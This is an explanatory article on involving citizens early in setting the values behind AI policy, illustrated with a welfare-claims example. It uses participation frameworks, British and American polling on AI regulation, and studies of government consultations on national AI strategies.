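# Public participation in setting the values underlying AI policy

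## What it means for citizens to set the values behind AI policy

Public participation in AI policy means giving people outside government a part in decisions about how a society uses and regulates artificial intelligence. IAP2 Canada, a branch of the International Association for Public Participation, defines public participation as any process that involves the public in solving a problem or making a decision and uses their input. This definition is broad enough to include both an online comment form and a binding vote.

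Most governments involve the public late, by publishing a document that officials have already written and inviting comments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, trace the American practice to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments before the final rule takes effect. The Australian government often issues a discussion paper and asks for replies. People who respond may persuade officials to tighten a definition or move a deadline, but by then the officials have usually settled what the policy is for. Early participation means asking people, before anyone has fixed the aims, which values the policy should serve and which should give way when two of them conflict.

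### Values, objectives and rules

A policy can be divided into values, objectives and rules. Values are what people think is worth protecting or pursuing, such as fairness, safety, privacy or prosperity, and each can support many different rules. Objectives express those values as results that an agency can aim for and an auditor can check. Rules set out what officials, companies and citizens must or may do to achieve those results.

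Suppose a welfare agency is considering an AI system that would check each benefit claim against tax and employment records, then grant or refuse the money within minutes, where a caseworker now takes weeks. In *What do the public think about AI?*, Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia (2023) reviewed mostly British research for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London. They found consistent concern about AI judging who is eligible for welfare, and a wish to be able to appeal against such decisions. The concern is hardly with AI in general, since nine in ten people in one British survey they cite saw AI that detects the risk of cancer as beneficial.

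| Layer | In the welfare case |
|---|---|
| Values | Prompt help for people without income; equal treatment of claimants; human responsibility for grave decisions; care with public money |
| Objectives | Decide most claims within a week; keep wrongful refusals below a stated rate |
| Rules | A claimant may appeal within 30 days; the agency must give written reasons |

Suppose the agency publishes a draft containing the rule "appeals within 30 days". A claimant comments that 30 days is too short for someone in hospital and asks for 60. It is a good comment, and the agency may well accept it, but only the deadline would change. The AI would still refuse claims on its own, and the claimant would still have no money coming in during the appeal.

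"No one should lose income without a person having looked at the case, even if claims take longer" is a different kind of statement. It is a value priority, a judgment about which value should give way and how far. Here speed gives way to human responsibility. The system could still grant claims by itself, but it could not refuse one or cut a payment. The agency would have to keep enough caseworkers to look at every proposed refusal. The one-week objective would have to be dropped, or apply only to claims that the AI approves. The appeals deadline would matter somewhat less, because a person would already have seen the case once.

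The layers overlap. The comment about the hospital contains a value (people shouldn't lose their rights because they are ill), and an alert official could recognize it and look for other rules that violate it. Drafters can still get plenty wrong when they turn a value priority into rules. A caseworker who clicks through sixty refusals an hour has, in some sense, "looked at" every one of them. So citizens who set values still depend on somebody to write the rules, and they need a way to check the result. But a value priority constrains many rules at once, including rules nobody has thought of yet, while an amendment to a draft usually changes only the rule it is about.

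### Consultation, deliberation and the citizens' assembly

Consultation is a form of participation in which the government openly invites comments, usually on a document it has already written. Anyone may answer, so in practice the respondents are self-selected from those who hear about the invitation and have the time and confidence to reply.

Deliberation is discussion in which people learn about a question, hear opposing reasons and may change their minds before they decide. It produces considered opinions, which can differ from the first answers people give a pollster. Britain's 2003 public debate on genetically modified (GM) crops is a small example. Alongside the open meetings, the organisers set up ten discussion groups of people with no significant involvement in the dispute, and each group met twice, two weeks apart. According to the Open University's *The GM Nation? debate*, a course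 text, these people became more convinced of some benefits, especially medical ones, but also more worried about the risks.

Surveys are better for finding out what a whole population thinks today. Field Reid and colleagues recognize this strength in representative surveys, but note that they can leave respondents with little control over the exercise. Deliberative research involves fewer people but can produce reasoned conclusions. The reasons behind a value priority matter a lot because whoever drafts the rules has to know why speed should give way and when the sacrifice becomes too great.

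A citizens' assembly is a group of people who deliberate on a public question. The organisers choose members by lottery (sortition), usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population in features such as age, sex, region and education. The body that commissions the assembly sets the question it must answer and the limits on what it may recommend. Over several days or weekends, members learn about the subject, question specialists and people with a stake in it, debate it in small groups, and draft recommendations for the government. In a good process, the government responds to the recommendations. An assembly on the welfare case might hear from caseworkers, the engineers who built the system and people who had lost a payment by mistake.

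### How much power the public gets

The name of a process, such as "assembly" or "consultation", does not determine how much its participants can change. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is still the best-known attempt to grade this. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and she drew most of her examples from that programme, urban renewal and anti-poverty work. She classed the bottom two of the ladder's eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, as non-participation. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, degrees of tokenism, because people may speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, counted as citizen power.

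One of her cases resembles a dispute that could arise over AI today. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials held a meeting to consult residents on a proposal for a Model Cities grant. Members of a local parents' association demanded to know why residents had not helped write it. The director replied that the proposal only requested planning money, and that residents would be deeply involved once the money came. He then told the 300 people present that the meeting itself was an example of participation in planning, and asked for a show of hands on each component of the proposal.

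Arnstein also distrusted surveys that leave out the alternatives. Poor mothers kept telling interviewers that they most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them didn't know what else was possible. She suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance might be an option. The same could easily happen to a claimant who is asked to comment only on a 30-day deadline.

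Practitioners today more often use the IAP2 Spectrum. IAP2 Australasia's *IAP2 Spectrum Evolution* dates it to 1998 and traces its roots to ideas from the 1960s. The current wording (IAP2, 2018) attaches a promise to each of five levels. The welfare column below is an illustration.

| Level | Promise to the public | In the welfare case |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | "We will keep you informed." | The agency explains the planned system in a leaflet |
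| Consult | To listen, acknowledge concerns and aspirations, and report how comments influenced the decision | The agency takes comments on the draft appeals rule |
| Involve | To work with people so that the options directly reflect their concerns, and report what difference they made | Claimants help sketch several ways of dividing work between AI and caseworkers |
| Collaborate | To seek advice on solutions and build recommendations into the decision as far as possible | Citizens and officials develop the options together and look for one they both prefer |
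| Empower | "We will implement what you decide." | Citizens decide whether AI may refuse a claim, and the agency complies |

An agency that promises only to "consult" the public still commits to reporting what difference the comments made. Aaronson and Moreno found that Australia, Colombia and the United States largely failed to do this when they consulted on AI.

These levels may change soon. IAP2 (2026) surveyed practitioners on proposed revisions until 17 June 2026. JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), written by a consultant who took part in the discussions, describes the recommendations that a working group sent to the association's international body in late July. The group proposed dropping "inform" as a level, reasoning that one-way communication gives nobody influence over a decision. It also proposed renaming "consult" to "providing input" and "empower" to "delegating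 authority". The five levels above remain current until the association approves the changes.

Arnstein meant her ladder as an accusation, while the spectrum is a planning tool. An organiser using the spectrum may legitimately pick a low level so long as the public knows which one it is. Under the association's code of ethics, practitioners should portray the public's role accurately and make commitments in good faith. The difference between the two scales matters for citizens' assemblies, most of which only advise. On Arnstein's ladder, a body that advises while officials keep the right to decide sits at placation, the top rung of tokenism. The same body could reach "collaborate" on the spectrum, provided the government adopts as much of its advice as it can.

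Neither scale fully shows which layer of a policy the public can influence. Arnstein did include setting "goals and policies" among the things that citizens with power would share in. The spectrum refers to problems, alternatives and solutions, and at the level of collaboration to "each aspect of the decision", but not to aims. An agency could therefore collaborate in good faith with claimants on the length of the appeals period after deciding in private that speed comes first. It is worth asking of any exercise both how much influence people have and what they have influence over.

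### Where early participation came from

The idea that citizens should be involved before policy aims are fixed draws heavily on arguments about biotechnology. In the mid-1980s, Denmark set up the Danish Board of Technology to assess new technologies and their effects on society. The Board developed the consensus conference, which is similar to a citizens' assembly but smaller, and held more than 20 between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia, an online collection of cases.

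*Between Consensus and Citizens* (Marris and Joly, 1999) describes the procedure. About 15 ordinary citizens spend two weekends preparing, and at the end of the second they write their own questions and choose experts from a list. On a third weekend they cross-examine those experts before an audience, then withdraw for about 24 hours to write a report, which goes to parliament and the press. The Board wanted lay people to assess a technology's likely effects before its development was final. The 1987 conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, took place while many of the choices were still open. The Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology* reports that Danish panels advised against government funding for food irradiation and genetic modification, and that parliament endorsed the advice.

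Other countries adopted the format of the consensus conference more readily than its timing. Britain held its first in 1994, on plant biotechnology, with 16 lay members picked from over 400 applicants. No politician had promised to act on the report, and it had a negligible effect on policy. In November 1997 the French government announced a public debate on GM organisms and, in the same press release, said it would authorise the cultivation of a GM maize. It promised to hold back approvals for other GM plants until the debate was over, but campaign groups still, understandably, called this a *fait accompli*. Marris and Joly suspect that several governments in those years adopted consensus conferences mainly to escape conflicts they could not otherwise resolve.

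Britain held a public debate on GM crops, called GM Nation?, in 2003. *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) records that the government pledged to consider lay views alongside those of its expert advisers when it decided whether farmers could grow the crops commercially. Six regional events led to between 400 and 700 local meetings, and people returned about 37,000 feedback forms. The final report found little support for early commercialisation and widespread mistrust of government and multinational companies. The Open University text lists complaints about a rushed timetable, the lack of a clear link to the decision, and a suspicion among some that ministers had already made up their minds. It also notes that participants had selected themselves and that, according to an independent assessment, outright opposition in the country was probably lower than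 the debate implied.

Whether public participation comes early depends on which decision it is meant to inform. Some people at the time thought GM Nation? was well timed because the decision on growing GM crops commercially was still pending. Its critics were concerned with decisions about the direction of research and the commitments of companies and public institutions, and it came years late for those.

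In response to these disappointments, Wilsdon and Willis (2004) called for public engagement to move "upstream", towards the research stage of innovation, in *See-through Science*, a pamphlet for the London think tank Demos. They objected to the questions officials asked as much as to the timing. Officials kept asking whether a technology was safe, while the public also wanted to know who needed it, who would control it and who would benefit. In the welfare case, an official might ask how often the system makes mistakes, while upstream engagement would also ask why the agency wants it and who gains if claims move faster.

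Wilsdon and Willis noted that the British government was already using the word "upstream" by then, though partly for its own reasons. Its ten-year science strategy promised upstream debate so that public scepticism caused by poor engagement would not hold technologies back. That goal overlaps with the pamphlet's only as long as the public approves of the technology. If citizens really can set the values, the agency may end up buying no system at all.

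Wilsdon and Willis were thinking of technologies still in the laboratory, and AI is well past that stage. Their idea still applies to AI if "upstream" refers to the stage of the policy rather than of the technology. A welfare agency that has not yet decided what it wants from AI is upstream in this sense, and so is a parliament that has not yet settled the purpose of a law.

### Trust, and two claims to test

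People often hope public engagement will build trust, a word that covers two things. Institutional trust is people's expectation that a government, regulator or company will act competently and in their interest. Trustworthiness is whether the institution deserves that expectation. An institution can have one without the other. A welfare agency might hold a friendly, well-publicised assembly, ignore every recommendation and enjoy better poll numbers for a year. Another might assign a caseworker to every refusal and get no credit for it. Field Reid and colleagues warn that tick-box participation puts the trustworthiness of decision-making at risk, even if it makes the institution look better.

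The case for early participation in AI policy rests partly on the claim that citizens can set values, not only refine drafts. For that to be true, people without special training must be able to weigh values such as speed and human responsibility against each other, agree closely enough to record a priority, and make it definite enough to rule out some policies. A sceptic will reply that people find out what they value only when they have something concrete to respond to, so it may be better to start with a draft.

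The other claim is that a policy gap, meaning a measured difference between what a policy does or aims at and what the public wants from it, reduces trust in institutions, and that participation can restore some of it. In *Democratizing AI*, a set of recommendations from the research institute Data & Society, Gilman offers a plausible explanation, which is that people trust processes they understand and can influence. Gilman also warns that badly designed participation can backfire, and the cynicism around GM Nation? is consistent with that warning. Surveys do suggest a gap on AI, but the gap may not be what causes low trust, since people have many other reasons to distrust a government. One claim could also be true without the other. If citizens turned out to be good at setting values but trust did not change, participation would need a different defence, perhaps that people are entitled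 to a say in what a welfare system is for.

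## How far AI policy departs from what the public wants

Researchers must measure the gap between AI policy and what the public wants before they can test whether it reduces trust. They pick a question of priorities, such as how to weigh safety against speed, and survey a sample of the public on it. They then judge where the policy falls on the same question and calculate the distance between the two.

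Pollsters are good at asking people what they want from AI policy. Placing a policy on the same scale as the survey answers is harder, because a law rarely contains a sentence that answers a survey question, and two careful readers may place the same law differently. The formula used to calculate the gap can also change which policy comes out closest to what the public wants.

### A scale from speed to safety

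Suppose a survey asks people to place themselves on a scale from 0 (release AI products as fast as possible) to 10 (put safety first, whatever the delay). If 30% choose 5 and 70% choose 9, the mean is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.8.

If 30% of people want a policy at 5 and 70% want it at 9, a policy at 7.8 matches average opinion, although nobody holds that position. The policy is 2.8 points from the first group and 1.2 points from the second, so the average distance between a citizen and the policy is 0.3 × 2.8 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 1.68 points. Moving the policy to 9 gives 70% of people exactly what they want and leaves the rest 4 points away, which reduces the average distance to 1.2 points.

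| Policy set at | Distance from the mean opinion | Average distance from citizens | Average squared distance | Distance from the worst-served citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 7.8 | 0 | 1.68 | 3.36 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

One can defend any of these policies by choosing the right column. The average distance is always smallest at the median citizen's position, which here is 9. The average squared distance is smallest at the mean, because squaring gives large distances much more weight. Someone who cares only about the worst-served citizen will choose 7, halfway between the two camps. Choosing a formula therefore involves judging how much a majority may gain at a minority's expense. Anyone who reports a policy gap should publish the full distribution of answers so that readers can apply the formula they think is fair.

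Most of the British figures below are cruder than this. They give the share of people who agree with a statement, so each statement has to be compared with policy separately.

### What Britons told pollsters, and what ministers did

In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 UK adults only about the regulation of AI. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports the results. Imogen Parker is an associate director of the institute, which campaigns for stronger rules, so the interpretation comes from one side of the debate.

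| What the institute asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Holding AI products back until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down | 89% agree |
| Restricting or banning some uses on ethical or social grounds, even if they bring economic benefit | Almost three-quarters agree |
| Keeping up with other countries on AI, even if this means lighter rules | 38% think it important |
| Government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's | 84% are concerned |
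| Power for government or regulators to halt the use of harmful tools | 89% support |
| Power to remove harmful tools from public access | 85% support |
| Mandatory safety testing | 82% support |
| Openness about AI's costs to society, communities and the environment | 85% support |

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Eighteen months after the election, it had not proposed a bill. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "big all-encompassing bill" and that she preferred to find specific areas that needed regulation. The institute published its results a day later, according to *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025).

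Parker calls this a severe misalignment, and for several rows of the table that seems right. But a person could agree with every line of the table and be content with five narrow laws instead of one broad bill, provided they covered the same issues. The better evidence of a gap is that a year later the narrow laws were mostly missing too. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the British rules, including the lack of requirements for safety evidence before release, independent checks on companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous system. Respondents had backed safety testing and the power to halt harmful tools by more than four to one.

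Ministers' statements about AI have changed more than the rules. Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026 and gave the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet. Narayan (2026) called public safety a "non-negotiable priority" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* and promised to legislate wherever necessary. Burnham put four principles to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham said that people must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, and that developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. He also said that independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies, and that AI should serve good ends, with the most capable models kept from people who would misuse them.

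Ministers now state a priority close to the one most respondents chose, but the rules don't yet reflect it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants common international principles before any dedicated British law. He is aiming for an agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, and the government has set no timetable for a bill. One exception is a clause that ministers added in October to a bill on cyber security. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, the rules would come closer to that priority, though Burnham concedes that the cyber bill doesn't fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

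### The argument over the government's priorities

Ministers can argue against a UK-only AI law without preferring speed to safety. In *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, Constantin (2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in December 2026 that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models. Narayan adds in his speech that capable models now circulate openly across borders, which limits what any one country can achieve. He also points out that the early factory laws achieved little for child workers until the state appointed inspectors in 1833, and concludes that expertise inside the state, such as the government's AI Security Institute, matters as much as legislation.

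Kendall (2026) argues in *Prepare or decline* that Britain's service economy is more exposed to AI than most, that the country fell behind in the internet age, and that wide adoption of AI can make Britain richer and fairer. She too wants humans to stay in control.

The critics mostly dispute that safety has to be traded for growth. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes British law on AI as patchy and confused, with many regulators and nobody to co-ordinate them. Large developers can pass liability to the smaller organisations that use their systems, although the developers are better placed to prevent harm. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, and believes neither need hold back growth where AI can be used safely. In its reply of 20 November, the government emphasised the existing regulators. Parker goes further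 and argues that weak rules slow adoption, since family doctors cite the lack of oversight as a barrier and large insurers want to exclude AI risks from companies' insurance. If she is right, the government's approach reduces both safety and growth.

The argument about access to new models is harder to answer from the polls. The institute asked whether people would accept lighter rules to keep up with other countries, and most would not. That is different from asking whether they would accept losing a useful product because its maker refused to comply with British law. On a related item, fewer than a quarter disagreed that the government should support British AI companies even if that meant going without more powerful foreign products. This suggests some willingness to accept the trade-off Reynolds describes, although backing a home industry is different from being shut out by a foreign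 one. No survey of the public can establish whether companies would in fact withhold their models.

People who agree that there is a gap can still disagree about whether policy or public opinion should change. In early summer 2025 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 3,727 UK adults. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy, half had used AI tools in the past year, and 26% used them every week. Regular users were more optimistic, and they were also more often young, male and well paid. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* likewise finds the public out of step with the government's agenda, but it recommends building public trust so that adoption can go faster, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute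 would rather change the policy.

The figures alone don't justify either remedy. If people fear AI because they have never used it, experience may well change their minds. But use and optimism could also be linked because optimists choose to use AI more, and many users stay worried. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October 2026, reports that half of Britons use AI weekly despite concerns about privacy and trust.

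### Americans, and the people who shape AI

In the United States, policy is harder to match with polling. A poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, published on 8 October 2026, found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Nine days earlier, President Trump had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

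The accord deals with how companies check their own systems, while the poll asked about pace, so no one can measure the gap between them. People who answered "too fast" could also favour any of several policies. Earlier American research, summarised in the British Social Attitudes study discussed below, suggests that conservatives tend to see AI as risky but still oppose regulating it. Some of the 64% may therefore want a slowdown but dislike most of the ways a government could bring one about.

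*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the US public's hopes and fears about AI with those of the people who steer it. The second group was the hundred people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential in the field, of whom 43 were chief executives or founders and 11 were billionaires. Three of the researchers read the magazine's interviews, marked passages about the uses and effects of AI, and sorted them into hopes and fears. For the public, the team built an interactive website and recruited a sample of 330 adults that matched the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning.

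The public worried most about losing control of AI and saw few benefits, while the influential group saw many benefits and talked about keeping AI under control through regulation. Younger people, academics and non-billionaires in the influential group came closest to public opinion. However, women and people of colour in that group often disagreed with their counterparts in the public sample, which is a reason to doubt that a demographically balanced expert panel can stand in for the population.

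The comparison is fundamentally weak because the two groups were speaking in different contexts. Members of the public answered a website's questions about their hopes and fears, while the people on the list were talking to journalists about their own achievements. People describing a product will naturally mention its benefits. Moreira and colleagues also suggest that calls for regulation serve to distract from the pursuit of profit, but counting hopes and fears cannot reveal motives. The study gives reason to think that leading figures in AI do not speak for the public, but it does not reliably measure how much their views differ.

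### What the percentages leave out

The institute found 89% support for safety by asking people whether they agreed with a sentence that made safety sound attractive and gave a vague slowdown as the only drawback. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, reports a poll that instead asked UK adults to choose between two attractive options, and 43% chose responsible development while 39% chose technological leadership. A minister and a campaigner could each quote their preferred figure in good faith, and the weight people give to safety probably depends on what they would have to give up for it.

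Small changes in how a finding is retold also matter. Parker writes that 89% consider it important that AI is regulated independently. TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* turns this into 89% support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Someone could hold the first view and still think, roughly as the government does, that Britain's existing independent regulators are enough.

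Many survey questions also let respondents support a measure without considering any tradeoff. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% of 3,513 UK residents surveyed said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. The rise is informative because the two figures are comparable, but the 72% figure is less informative on its own, since respondents could select as many of eight reassuring measures as they liked without having to give anything up.

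Even the 89% question doesn't specify how long the delay would be, and "proved to be safe" has no agreed threshold. A claimant in the welfare example might want the AI system held back until it is proved safe, then feel differently on learning that payments would keep taking weeks for another winter. Pollsters could get closer to a value priority by asking one group whether to wait a month, another a year and another five years, and seeing where support drops.

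People also answer questions about things they have barely heard of. In the poll that the Center for Data Innovation reports, 40% did not know that leading laboratories are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and 21% thought creating it was a good idea. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, and that the government replied that this was not the right approach. The poll doesn't establish that this reply departs from what the public wants, because people who don't think creating superintelligence is a good idea may be unsure or may oppose a ban. In the same poll, a ban on new AI research was the only policy that more people opposed than supported.

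People's first answers to poll questions also change with the news. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026 after a week of public warnings about AI, and a gap between policy and public opinion measured that week might have shrunk by spring. Considered opinions may be steadier, which is one reason The Health Foundation's *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) combines polling with a deliberative exercise.

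### Division behind the average

A single percentage can also cover people who want opposite things. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, part of the long-running British Social Attitudes series, analysed the survey behind the 72% figure by political outlook. For each of eight uses of AI, respondents rated how beneficial and how worrying it was. Subtracting concern from benefit gives a net score between −3 and +3. The researchers then compared the most left-wing third with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian. Four of the eight uses give the picture:

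| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

People on the left and right almost entirely agree about using AI for cancer scans. On welfare, people on the left think the worries outweigh the benefits, while people on the right narrowly do not. On the left, 43% worried that AI would judge eligibility less accurately and 23% worried about discrimination, compared with 28% and 8% on the right. The right was somewhat more likely to see speed as a benefit (55% to 49%). Political outlook was still linked, though fairly weakly, to views on most uses of AI after the researchers allowed for income, age, education, ethnicity and digital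 skills.

Regulation divides people far less. Laws and regulations would make 76% of the left-wing group and 70% of the right-wing group more comfortable with AI. But this is agreement on having rules, and the welfare figures suggest that the two groups could disagree about what the rules should say. A left-wing respondent may want a law that stops an AI system from refusing claims, while a right-wing one may want a law that lets it work faster under supervision, and a government could cite the same figures in support of either.

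A survey of the general population can include too few members of a small group to measure their views precisely. In a random sample of 1,928 people, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. A minority that makes up 4% of the population would contribute about 77 people to that sample, and the margin for that group would be about 11 points. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,911 UK adults from December 2025, deliberately recruited 250 Black British and 250 South-East Asian respondents, which reduces the margin for each group to about 6 points.

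### When a gap is no fault in the policy

Sometimes a policy departs from what people ask for because it serves what they value. A voter may want AI products to be safe and believe that a certain test would make them safe. If the test doesn't work, a government that refuses to require it shares the voter's concern for safety but disagrees about whether the test works. Reynolds's argument describes such a case if his prediction is correct. He would still need to give the public some evidence for that prediction, since any minister can claim to know better than the public.

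A gap between policy and public opinion may also protect a minority. Facial recognition in policing is one of the uses of AI that Britons as a whole view most favourably, but 39% of them are concerned about it, and the figure rises to 57% among Black respondents. Sippy and colleagues connect the difference to growing evidence that the technology is biased against people from ethnic minorities. Everyone may gain a little if the police find wanted people faster, but the innocent people they stop by mistake come disproportionately from a few groups. A government might be right to restrict the technology even though this would move policy away from average opinion. The Joint Committee on Human Rights counts equality and an effective remedy among the rights the state must protect from AI, and these rights would give minorities little protection if they depended on the majority's approval.

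The minority can also be the less cautious side. Suppose the 30% who chose 5 on the scale are patients waiting for a treatment that AI helped to design, and the 70% who chose 9 are healthy. A policy at 9 still gives the smallest average distance, because each point of distance counts the same for everyone. But if each point matters more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as much to a patient as to a healthy person, the best policy jumps from 9 to 5. To estimate that ratio, someone would have to ask the patients how a delay in treatment affects them.

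## Involving citizens before a policy is drafted

A government can ask people about AI at any time between first noticing a problem and reviewing a law years later. The later it asks, the less they can usually change. Political scientists commonly divide the life of a policy into stages, shown here for the welfare agency considering an AI system to decide claims. Real policies often skip stages or return to earlier ones.

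| Stage | What officials do | What the public can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Decide which problem deserves attention | Whether slow payments call for AI at all, or for more caseworkers |
| Fixing aims | Decide what to achieve and what may give way | Whether speed or human responsibility comes first |
| Drafting | Turn the aims into objectives and rules | The appeals deadline, the permitted error rate, exemptions |
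| Adopting | Sign the policy or put it to a vote | Acceptance or rejection of the whole, perhaps a few amendments |
| Applying | Buy the system, train staff, write guidance | How carefully caseworkers check a refusal; single decisions, through appeals |
| Reviewing | Compare the results with the aims | In principle everything, but the agency now has a contract and fewer caseworkers |

Agencies often complete the first two stages without holding any public event. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many American state leaders decide how an agency should use AI without first settling whether it should. AI systems already affect decisions on food aid, health cover and disability payments for tens of millions of low-income Americans, so deciding against AI in those programmes now means withdrawing systems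 already in use.

Officials also make value judgments when they apply a law, because few laws specify how to resolve every conflict. The public has little access to that stage either. As the EU's AI Act passed into law, Reeve, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, pointed out that it made no definite provision for involving the public directly in its implementation. The Act did provide for an advisory forum of businesses, civil society and others, whose sub-groups could include members of the public.

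### National AI strategies

A national AI strategy sets out what a government wants from AI and what it will pay for, so it is an obvious occasion to ask the public about aims. In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable (2023) examined whether governments in a sample of 68 countries and the EU had done so. By October 2022, 43 had a strategy, and 18 of those had tried to involve citizens in it. Only 13 of the 18 had made the process open to anyone who wished to comment.

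In 12 of the 18 cases, the government began by consulting experts from business, professional associations and the state. Eight of those governments then wrote a draft or a discussion paper before consulting the wider public. India, Indonesia, Jordan and Peru asked for comments only after publishing the finished strategy. Uruguay asked for comments first on the principles that should guide the strategy and later on a draft. France described some possible courses of action and invited people to add their own, which brought in 2,407 contributions. Norway asked for views without supplying any document and got 51 responses.

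Most of the other totals were also small, with 28 comments in Uruguay, 46 in the United States and 413 in Britain. Industry supplied 44% of the British responses and academia 32%. People with no affiliation sent 9% of the American ones. Aaronson and Zable explain this using the economist Mancur Olson's argument that most people reasonably ignore public affairs because one voice changes so little, and become active only when an issue affects them or their family. Companies and professional bodies, however, pay staff to follow these issues. Governments did little to offset this imbalance. They ran almost all the consultations online, usually for about a month and sometimes for only two weeks, and their background papers assumed that readers already understood AI.

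Four of the 18 governments offered evidence that the comments had made a difference. Chilean officials reworded objectives and added new ones, including one to promote rules on personal data. American officials added a priority on working with the private sector when they revised their strategy in 2019. An official in Uruguay answered each comment and described how the strategy would incorporate it. The German evidence is weaker because Aaronson and Zable only infer some influence from a long summary of the comments.

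### Later calls for comment

Aaronson and Moreno repeated the exercise for three more recent consultations. The Australian percentages refer to the 447 submissions that the government published.

| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
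| Who answered | Individuals 36%, firms 24%, research bodies 15%, non-profits 14% | Individuals 74%, firms 9%, research bodies 8%, non-profits 5% | Academia 58%, private sector 25%, public bodies 11%, civil society 4% |
| Material supplied | Discussion paper and related documents | Background, definitions and 52 questions | A draft, released two days earlier and missing from the call itself |
| Time to reply | Two months | Five weeks | Nine days |
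| Evidence of use | A published response; a temporary expert group | One speech, no account of changes | A statement that comments had "improved" the text |

The United States received about one response for every million people. Australia received more responses from a much smaller population, and its officials also met about 550 people at round tables and an online town hall. Aaronson and Moreno suspect that a scandal made Australians more willing to comment. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used automation to claw back welfare payments.

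Some commenters seem to have influenced how the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) weighed safety against openness. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) found that NTIA barely referred to the public comments in its final report, but this verdict is a little too harsh. One footnote in the report quotes 17 comments, all about marginal risk, meaning the danger that a downloadable model adds to what closed models and older tools such as search engines already make possible. While the call for comments was still open, the head of NTIA said that the agency had already learned the importance of this measure, and the agency adopted it in the report. This choice comes close to prioritising one value over another, since a measure that sets aside existing dangers makes a restriction harder to justify. The commenters quoted in the footnote were companies, organisations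 and researchers, although private individuals had sent three-quarters of the comments.

Response numbers have risen sharply since then. In 2025 the White House asked for views on an AI Action Plan. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 10,068 submissions, 93% of them from individuals. About 95% of the individuals wrote about copyright, mostly in a few angry lines. President Trump had already set the aim. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, his order of 23 January called for action to sustain and enhance America's "AI dominance", and the request for comments followed on 6 February.

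IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from a professional association for privacy specialists, compares the finished plan with the 755 submissions that came from organisations. The plan took up their requests for AI education, data centres and energy supply. It included no copyright guidance, privacy law or guardrails for high-risk uses, though many had asked for these. This may be partly because the plan avoided legislation altogether. Still, most of the requests it adopted served the aim in the January order, while those it left out would have limited that aim.

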